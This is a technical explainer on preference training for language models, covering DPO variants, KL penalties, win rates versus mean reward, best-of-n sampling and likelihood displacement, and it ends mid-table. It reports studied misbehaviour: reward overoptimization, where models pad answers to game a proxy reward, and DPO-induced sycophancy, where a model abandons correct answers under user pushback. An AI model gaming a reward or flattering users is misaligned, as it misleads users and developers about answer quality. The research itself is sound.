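Their method, χPO, changes DPO by replacing log z in the loss with z + log z, where z is the ratio of the new probability to the old, and by capping extreme values. They tested it by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize online posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summary to a baseline summary. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

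| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results of the two methods are practically the same, but χPO tolerates a weak penalty or too much training, which ruined the DPO models. Part of this advantage comes from stronger regularization, because at the same β, χPO also kept the model closer to its starting point in KL. The experiment didn't test rare or harmful behavior. The theory also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can match its main guarantee for preferences in general.

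Chi-squared divergence strictly penalizes responses that are rare under the reference model, which makes a good rare response just as hard to promote as a bad one.

### When a KL limit does restrain harm

A KL limit can be a safeguard if it is tight enough and applies to the right text. To guarantee that a harmful compliance rate of 0.01% stays below 0.1% after training, a developer would have to keep KL(new, old) on dangerous requests below 0.0014 nats per response. For a 500-token response, that is about three millionths of a nat per token. Few useful rounds of training could meet such a limit on every prompt, but a developer might be able to enforce it on dangerous requests, where the aim is to leave behavior unchanged.

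*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) applies KL selectively in this way. It deals with services that fine-tune a model on data uploaded by customers, some of which may be harmful. The researchers run a guardrail model, a classifier that detects unsafe text, on each training response as it unfolds. For each segment, it gives a probability s that the response is safe so far. The training loss at each token is then

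s · (ordinary imitation loss) + (1 − s) · λ · KL(new, reference)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In safe segments, the model learns from the data as usual. In unsafe segments, the loss keeps it close to the reference model, which was already trained to be safe.

The researchers prove that the trained model's rate of harmful responses is at most the original model's rate plus a term that depends on the guardrail's errors and the length of the segments. They also report a 20.41% improvement in safety over the best earlier defense.

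The limit depends on the guardrail's accuracy, because the model imitates a harmful segment almost in full if it gets a high s. When the researchers used guardrails only to filter out whole examples, replacing one that missed 3% of harmful examples with one that missed 18% lowered the safety score on a standard test from 79% to 56%. They found the segment-by-segment method more robust to the choice of guardrail, probably because a response that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe overall can still be rated unsafe partway through.

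## Does a higher reward score mean a higher win rate?

Preference training moves a model toward higher reward, and a KL penalty limits how far it moves. Developers often report a win rate to show that the training worked, but a model with a higher mean reward can have a lower win rate. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and an opponent's responses all have a reward of 0. A model whose responses all have a reward of 1 wins σ(1), or 73%, of comparisons. A model whose responses have a reward of 6 half the time and −2 the other half has a mean reward of 2, but it wins only 56%, the average of σ(6) = 99.8% and σ(−2) = 11.9%.

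Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the reward gives the reason:

r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) = log( P / (1 − P) )

where P is the chance that the judge prefers y to y₀. The right-hand side is the log-odds of P, which statisticians also call its logit. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1. Raising P from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the reward, and so does raising it from 99.3% to 99.8%. The 6-or-−2 model gets its high mean from responses that win by margins far larger than they need.

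### Which evaluations can preference data support?

Zhang and Ranganath prove their theorem about win rates from two conditions on an evaluation:

- Preference consistency: if there is only one prompt, one response from the model and one from the opponent, the evaluation must be a strictly increasing function h of the chance that the judge prefers the model's response.
- Prevalence consistency: the evaluation of a mixture must be the weighted average of its parts. If a model acts like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times A's plus 0.3 times B's. The same goes for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

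Every real evaluation is a mixture of cases with one prompt and two responses, so the conditions leave only

score = E[ h( P(y preferred to y₀, given x) ) ]

Zhang and Ranganath call this an h-win rate. If h leaves P unchanged, the h-win rate is the ordinary win rate. If h converts P to log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the h-win rate is the mean reward minus the opponent's mean reward. The table applies three choices of h to the opening example.

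| h | Reward always 1 | Reward 6 or −2 |
|---|---|---|
| P (win rate) | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| log P | −0.31 | −1.06 |
| log-odds of P (reward difference) | 1 | 2 |

The theorem allows all three, so it can't settle whether a developer should trust the win rate or the mean reward. It does exclude some common scores, such as how accurately a model ranks a fixed set of response pairs, because the model may almost never write those responses. (DPO's training loss has this weakness too, so it can improve while the win rate falls.)

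### One best model, but different rankings

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward has the best chance of being preferred over any given alternative. Since h is increasing, that response also maximizes every h-win rate. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a model that always gives this response maximizes all these scores. If training were perfect and unrestricted, the choice of h wouldn't matter.

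Real training doesn't reach that optimum, and a KL penalty keeps the model away from it by design. With the penalty, the best model has the form of the RLHF solution given earlier, with the reward replaced by the average of h(P) over the opponent's responses. The choice of h therefore affects how much probability each response gets.

Suppose the reference model gives three responses equally often: a terrible one with reward −6, an acceptable one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 1. The table compares two models that each have a KL divergence of 0.36 nats from the reference model. One has the highest mean reward possible at that divergence, and the other has the highest possible win rate against the reference model.

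| | Best for mean reward | Best for win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Terrible response | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Acceptable response | 37.1% | 29.8% |
| Good response | 61.1% | 66.9% |
| Mean reward | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Win rate | 67.5% | 67.8% |

The model whose win rate is 0.3 percentage points higher gives the terrible response almost twice as often. Once a response loses nearly every comparison, making it even worse hardly lowers the win rate but still lowers the mean reward.

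Learning which response is best can also be much easier than learning the right probabilities for all of them. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) assumes that the best response leads by a clear margin. It proves that the expected loss from choosing the reward model's favorite then shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. Existing bounds for the whole KL-limited model shrink only in inverse proportion to that number. A reward model could therefore identify the best response long before it produces the right probabilities for the others, which may include the dangerous ones.

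### When no reward function fits

If preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, different choices of h can favor different responses even without a KL penalty. Suppose an opponent gives two responses equally often. Judges prefer response A to the first 99.9% of the time and to the second 40% of the time, and they prefer response B to each of them 72% of the time. B has the higher win rate (72% against 70%), but A has the higher average log-odds (3.3 against 0.9).

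The best response can also depend on the opponent. In the earlier example, people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. If they also prefer C to A 60% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry model rules out, then the response most likely to win is A against B, B against C, and C against A. Such a cycle can occur when a data set combines users who disagree.

One solution is to let the opponent optimize its own win rate too, as in Nash learning from human feedback. In this example, both sides end up with a mixture of 50% A, 25% B and 25% C. No response wins more than half of its comparisons against that mixture.

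### Training on the preference probability

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) object to using the log-odds of preference as a training target, which they show both RLHF and DPO do when the Bradley-Terry model holds. If every recorded comparison favors y over y′, the fitted reward gap is infinite, and the optimal model never writes y′, however strong the KL penalty. This can easily happen by chance, since even if people prefer y only 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favor it 51% of the time.

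Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses P itself, which can't exceed 1. Suppose the reference model writes y and y′ equally often, and judges always prefer y. Against that mixture, y wins 75% of the time and y′ 25%. The best model then writes y 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% of the time with β = 0.1, so the developer can still use β to control how far the model moves from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less than DPO in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

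A bounded target has the drawback of depending on the responses used for comparison, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains for IPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, improving a response's reward from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to its win rate against a response with reward 0, but only 0.16 points against one with reward −6. Mean reward increases by the same amount in both cases.

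In practice, the choice of h may matter less than whether training reaches its target. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with h set to P, log P or log-odds, each at four strengths of KL penalty, and no choice of h was consistently best. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. The training loss a model reached predicted its win rate better than h or the penalty strength did. With log-odds on that data, training directly on the judge that had labeled the preferences gave a lower win rate than training on a learned reward model at all four penalty strengths.

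### Is win rate the right target for safety?

To be grounded in preference data, an evaluation only has to use judges' choices and count each response as often as it occurs. A lost comparison counts the same whether the response was clumsy or catastrophic, so a model that gives usable weapon instructions once in 1,000 responses can still have a win rate of 99.9%.

Mean reward can penalize a terrible response more heavily than win rate does, but only if the reward model scores it accurately. A response 10 points below a normal one should win about one comparison in 22,000, and a response 20 points below should win one in 485 million. No realistic data set would contain enough comparisons with normal responses to distinguish the two. Comparisons between terrible responses would help, but developers would have to collect them on purpose.

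Prevalence consistency also rules out measures that safety testers need. Suppose one model always fails on a request and another never does. A mixture that picks between them with equal probability on each try fails at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time, while the average of the two models' any-of-ten rates is 50%. The any-of-ten rate is not grounded in Zhang and Ranganath's sense, but it is the right measure of the risk from someone who keeps trying. Win rate is a reasonable summary of what judges like in ordinary use, but a developer who optimizes it needs a separate limit on dangerous responses.

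### Best-of-n sampling and saturation

Best-of-n sampling raises reward without training. The developer draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If there are no ties and the judge always picks the response with the higher reward, best-of-n sampling has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against the reference model. It loses only when the reference model's single response has the highest reward of all n + 1 responses, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1) because each response is equally likely to be the best.

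For the KL divergence, let u be the share of the reference model's responses that a given response beats. Under the reference model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so

KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ · ln( nuⁿ⁻¹ ) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last column of the table assumes that rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| n | Win rate | KL divergence | Mean reward |
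|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 nats | 0.56 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.40 nats | 1.54 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 nats | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 nats | 3.24 |

Between n = 100 and n = 1,000, the win rate is already close to its maximum, but the mean reward grows by 0.73 and the KL divergence by 2.3 nats. A developer who tracked only the win rate would have little reason to think the model was still changing.

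Researchers had often treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper limit, and that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit on the win rate. They give the example of a model that writes a good and a bad response equally often. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the good one, but half of the comparisons are then ties, which count as half a win, so the win rate approaches 75%. The KL divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

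These results hold whatever the reward model measures. If the reward model gave every possible response a fixed random number, best-of-100 would still win 99% of comparisons by that model's scores. Such a win rate shows only that the selection worked, so an independent judge is needed to tell whether the responses got better.

### When true reward falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens under an independent judge. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

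best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so four times the KL divergence of the peak wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

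Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had an effect similar to stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

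Kwa and colleagues also showed that independent light-tailed errors waste only part of the optimization, so such errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They saw optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

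The true reward doesn't always rise and then fall as optimization increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that differs from the true reward by a constant ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n sampling with it can't reduce the true reward. The true reward can also decline from the start, or decline and then improve. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the responses that optimization selects. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two common responses, which the proxy ranks correctly, and a worse one that appears 2% of the time and has the highest proxy reward. The proxy looks informative on ordinary samples, but strong optimization concentrates on the rare bad response.

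Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They model the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation v, and prove that the average true reward can rise by at most

v · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2qM) ) )

where K is the KL limit, M is the number of comparisons and q is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term is the most that any model can gain by moving that far. The M term appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

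In one set of experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward under best-of-n closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the diminishing returns. The experiments used neither human preferences nor a trained policy.

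On a practical task, true performance can also fall early. In the legal reasoning experiment described earlier, *Better Call Reward* reports that the proxy rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 test examples fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was then only about 0.007 nats, probably averaged per token. By the end of training, the answers were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal jargon, but accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points.

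### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the right order. But accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same reward to all the responses the model being trained is likely to write. They measure the spread of rewards with reward variance, the variance of the rewards over that model's responses. The minimum training time grows as the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes that minimum ten times as long.

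The experiment testing this used one reward model as the ground truth and five others trained on different data. It also included a perfectly accurate model, made by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. This model's rewards had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five imperfect models. The imperfect models correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. The table shows how strongly each property correlated with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training data.

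| Property of the reward model | Correlation with true gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the model's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

Accuracy in a reward model isn't harmful, even though the correlations are negative. They come from a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow. With longer training, the gains from inaccurate models leveled off sooner and could reverse. For best-of-n, which uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

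*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), however, cites a 2025 comparison in which accuracy on human preferences predicted the outcome of RLHF better than other measures did. The two findings are compatible if ordinary reward models differ more in accuracy than in variance. Validation accuracy can still mislead. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tasks, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers use them to train a model.

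Low variance could be a particular problem for rare failures. If a model complies with one dangerous request in 1,000, and the rewards are 1 for refusing and −1 for complying, the variance is 0.004. If it complied with half of them, the variance would be 1. Training may therefore be slow to remove the last few failures, even if the reward model recognizes every one.

### What the judge adds

A win rate also includes whatever the judge likes apart from quality. Suppose a judge effectively adds 0.5 to the reward of the longer response. A model that is no better than its opponent but always writes more then wins σ(0.5), or 62%, of comparisons. A length-controlled win rate tries to remove this effect by fitting

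P = σ( quality difference + c · length difference )

and then setting the length difference to zero, which gives 50% in this example. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction of this kind for AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which a language model compares each model's answers with a baseline's.

Length control doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may remove some of the credit for a necessary safety warning that makes an answer longer. It also doesn't correct for other effects of style. RM-Bench includes pairs of responses that test whether a reward model prefers length and formatting to substance. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Refusals often begin with an apology, so training on such a score might increase needless refusals or add apologies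 to harmful answers.

Selective reporting can also inflate win rates on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter prompts and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues criticized the site for letting some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. This amounts to best-of-n sampling on measurement error. If ten versions are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 1 percentage point, the best result will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

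Even an unbiased count of such votes would be weak evidence of safety. Visitors choose their own prompts, and few visitors are likely to test for dangerous behavior. Those who ask for something dangerous may well vote for the model that helps them, so a developer could gain votes by making its model refuse less.

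## Does DPO make the preferred answers more likely?

DPO can reduce its loss without making the preferred response in each training pair more likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log ratios of new to old probability.

Suppose the reference model gives both responses a probability of 0.10, and after training the preferred one has 0.05 and the rejected one 0.01. The log ratios are log 0.5 = −0.69 and log 0.1 = −2.30, so the difference is 1.61. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 (log 2) to 0.616 (−log σ(0.161)), even though the preferred response is half as likely as before. Model 2 in the table reaches the same loss by making the preferred response five times as likely.

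| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| Model 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.616 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.616 |

Real training can resemble Model 1. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks GPT-2 Medium over 1,000 passes through 100 preference pairs. The average log probability fell from −247 to −308 for the preferred responses and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. The gap between them grew from 12 to 129 nats, so the loss fell even though both kinds of response became far less likely.

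### Where the lost probability goes

During DPO training, the average log probability of the preferred responses can fall even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The paper calls it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The DPO loss pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down equally hard. If a model could adjust each token's logit separately, a preferred token would always gain probability. But a model computes all its logits from one hidden embedding, a vector that represents the text so far. A token's logit is the inner product of this embedding and the token's own vector, called its unembedding. Training moves the hidden embedding toward the preferred token's unembedding and away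 from the rejected one's, which changes the logits of other tokens too.

An invented example with one-dimensional vectors shows how training can make the preferred answer less likely. Suppose the unembedding is 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", as if it measured how strongly each word denies something. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. A step of size 1 changes the three logits by −1, −2 and +1. If the words started out equally likely, "No" falls from 33% to 11%, "Never" falls to 4%, and "Yes" rises to 84%. The loss still improves because the probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never".

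Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's log probability falls faster the more its unembedding aligns with the rejected token's, and the more the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the difference between those two unembeddings. They tested this on prompts that ask whether the model would say a given statement. After ordinary training on one-word answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt.

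| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

In the first three rows, the paired words have similar meanings, and some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning. In the last row, the paired words are opposites, and the displacement was benign.

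These figures show the largest drop at any point in training, and the shift to an opposite meaning was often brief. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points after 5 steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no". In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" was 84 points higher after 100 steps than before training. The harm can therefore depend on when a developer stops training.

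### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues found a more serious case when they trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request. A judge labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the better one. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

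After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. The DPO loss decreased as intended, so a developer who watched only the loss would have concluded that the models had learned to refuse more reliably. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop in refusals.

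With about 370 requests in batches of 32, one pass through the data is about a dozen updates. Since the single-word models often recovered after a bad start, longer training might have changed the result. But developers often train with DPO for only one or a few passes, so an early failure can easily end up in the finished model.

### Finding the pairs that cause displacement

To find the responsible pairs, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H₁ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings at each token of the preferred response, and H₂ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

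CHES = H₁ · H₂ − |H₁|²

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs with low, medium or high scores. The preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. Two other measures of similarity, one based on wording and the other on the final hidden embedding, didn't predict displacement.

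CHES also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because almost all of the inner products are positive. The researchers therefore replaced the sums with averages when filtering the refusal data. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, which mostly contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. They also tried adding a term to the loss that rewards imitating the preferred response and, separately, using human-labeled pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer.

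| Training | Change in log probability of preferred responses, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the imitation term did, although the preferred refusals still became less likely. In Llama, their log probability fell by 27.7 nats, which makes a typical preferred refusal about a trillion times less likely. The model could still refuse more often because a refusal can be worded in a vast number of ways, and other wordings became more likely. The log probability of the preferred responses is therefore an imperfect measure of behavior too.

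The filtered sets had only about 18 pairs, so those models probably also received much less training. Less training could explain a smaller drop in refusals, but not an increase. When the researchers kept more than 15% of the pairs, refusal rates fell again.

### Ranking the preferred response higher

A weaker hope for DPO is that the preferred response ends up more likely than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the share of pairs where this is true "ranking accuracy". It differs from reward accuracy, which compares the two log ratios. If the rejected response starts out 100 times as likely as the preferred one and ends up 50 times as likely, the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy but not for ranking accuracy.

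Most of the preference-trained models tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common data sets. On one of these, AlpacaFarm, four models scored 40% to 42%, whereas perfect training would typically have given 93% to 99%. Length explains part of the gap, since preferred responses are usually longer and longer texts have lower probabilities. With probabilities averaged per token, the four models scored 53% or 54%, still well below the ideal.

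The reference model's starting point makes many rankings hard to correct. If the rejected response starts out c nats more likely than the preferred one, the ranking becomes correct only when

loss on the pair ≤ −log σ(βc)

With β = 0.1, the loss on a pair must fall from 0.693 to 0.127 to correct a 20-nat gap, and to 0.007 to correct a 50-nat gap. Training can therefore reduce the loss a long way without correcting the order. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's preference data, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest point.

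Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality, since a model could rank fixed texts well and still write badly. Early in their training runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still decreasing at that point, so the usual check for overfitting did not detect the drop in win rate.

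### Why a lower loss can mean a lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate.

The loss is computed only on the recorded pairs, while the win rate depends on whatever the model writes. In the opening example, suppose judges always rank the preferred response first, the rejected one second and everything else last, and that ties count as half a win. Model 1 then wins 43% of comparisons with the reference model, and Model 2 wins 72%, though their losses are equal. Model 1 has a better loss than the reference model but a worse win rate. If the other responses were better than both responses in the pair, Model 1 would win 57%. The recorded pair doesn't show how the other responses compare with the two in it.

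The other reason still applies even if the developer draws every pair from the current model. The DPO loss is lowest when the model's log ratios correctly predict how often judges choose each response, which may not be when its win rate is highest. Suppose a reference model writes A and B equally often, judges prefer A 70% of the time, and β is 1. A model that writes A 70% of the time has a loss of 0.66 and a win rate of 54% against the reference model. Writing A 99% of the time raises the win rate to 60% but also raises the loss to 0.71.

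Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers to choose checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) by win rate or another measure besides the loss. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) supports this advice with training runs in which the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was not the best one.

Validation loss can be a poor guide to choosing DPO training settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, varying β and the learning rate. They scored each choice of settings by its regret, which is 0 for the best settings tried and 1 for the worst. Choosing the settings with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on benchmarks with fixed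 answers. For the smallest model, the settings chosen this way were the worst of those tried on the chat benchmarks.

This comparison is not an entirely fair test of the loss, because β is part of the loss formula and changes its scale. But when Mahadik and colleagues compared only runs with the same β, the rank correlation between a lower loss and better overall performance still varied from −0.67 to 0.67. The choice of settings matters a good deal. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best settings would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst settings tried left models performing worse than before DPO.

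### Recent remedies

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) attribute displacement to a KL penalty that covers only the responses in the data. They prove that the DPO loss also corresponds to a version of the RLHF problem with this limited penalty. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, every optimal solution to that version lowers the probabilities of the responses in the data, including the preferred ones, to at most 1/e (about 37%) of their original values.

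Their alternative, SquaredPO, in effect divides the usual β for each response by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. If a preferred response becomes half as likely, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back toward the reference model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize online posts and measured win rates against the original model, including for χPO, the method based on chi-squared divergence.

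| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO reduced this displacement but didn't eliminate it, and it had a higher win rate only with longer training. In this experiment SquaredPO mostly prevented damage, since none of the methods improved much on the original model.

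Other variants have yet to show a clear advantage. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 versions of DPO on grade-school math with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The best two, one of which was designed to prevent displacement, scored about 4 percentage points above plain DPO, but neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

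Keeping the preferred responses likely doesn't prevent all side effects either. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on preference pairs about financial filings, using DPO with an imitation term. The preferred responses kept roughly their original probability, and over 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected responses came from making the rejected ones less likely. The model's accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed, but its accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 percentage points. The preference data had no examples of either task. Yuan ran no comparison without the imitation term, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the training caused the drop.

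A falling probability for the preferred response is still a useful warning sign. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports that, across 16 DPO settings for tool-using agents, the best guide to choosing a checkpoint was whether correct responses stayed more likely than under the reference model, ahead of the size of the gap and the accuracy on pairs. But Yuan's results and the filtered refusal data show that this check can miss harm or raise a false alarm.

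### DPO in a current training recipe

DPO is still used to train models, including *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models. Its developers deliberately pair responses of very different quality. For about half of the pairs used to train the 7-billion-parameter chat model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. This is broadly consistent with Razin and colleagues' advice to pair clearly distinct responses, but the two models' responses differ in more than quality.

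*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Olmo model gave up a correct answer when a user objected 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it. The DPO pairs prefer answers from a larger Qwen3 model over answers from a smaller one. The larger model gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and Olmo apparently learned this difference along with the difference in quality. When the researchers trained Olmo on only these pairs and swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

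Ordinary training on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that learn from both preferred and rejected responses produced at least as large an increase as DPO. Blank and colleagues didn't measure likelihood displacement, so the increase may be a separate side effect. They found no overt examples of the behavior in the preference data, and removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect. A developer could inspect the pairs, see the loss fall on them and still miss the problem, because it appeared only when the researchers had users challenge the model's correct answers.

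## What is lost when many people or many goals share one reward?

Reward and win rate can disagree even when one judge makes all the comparisons. In practice, many people make the comparisons, and RLHF and DPO fit a single reward to all their choices. Developers often also combine several goals, such as accuracy, safety and brevity, into one reward. Both kinds of merging discard information, and training can then make a model worse by the standards its developers care about.

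### A majority that cares less

Suppose each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each response, and chooses between responses x and y according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(user prefers x to y) = σ( k · (u(x) − u(y)) )

The constant k is the Bradley-Terry temperature. Despite the name, a higher k makes choices less random. The table shows two groups of users with k = 5.

| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
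|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 88% |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Everyone (average) | 0.24 | 0.40 | 53% |

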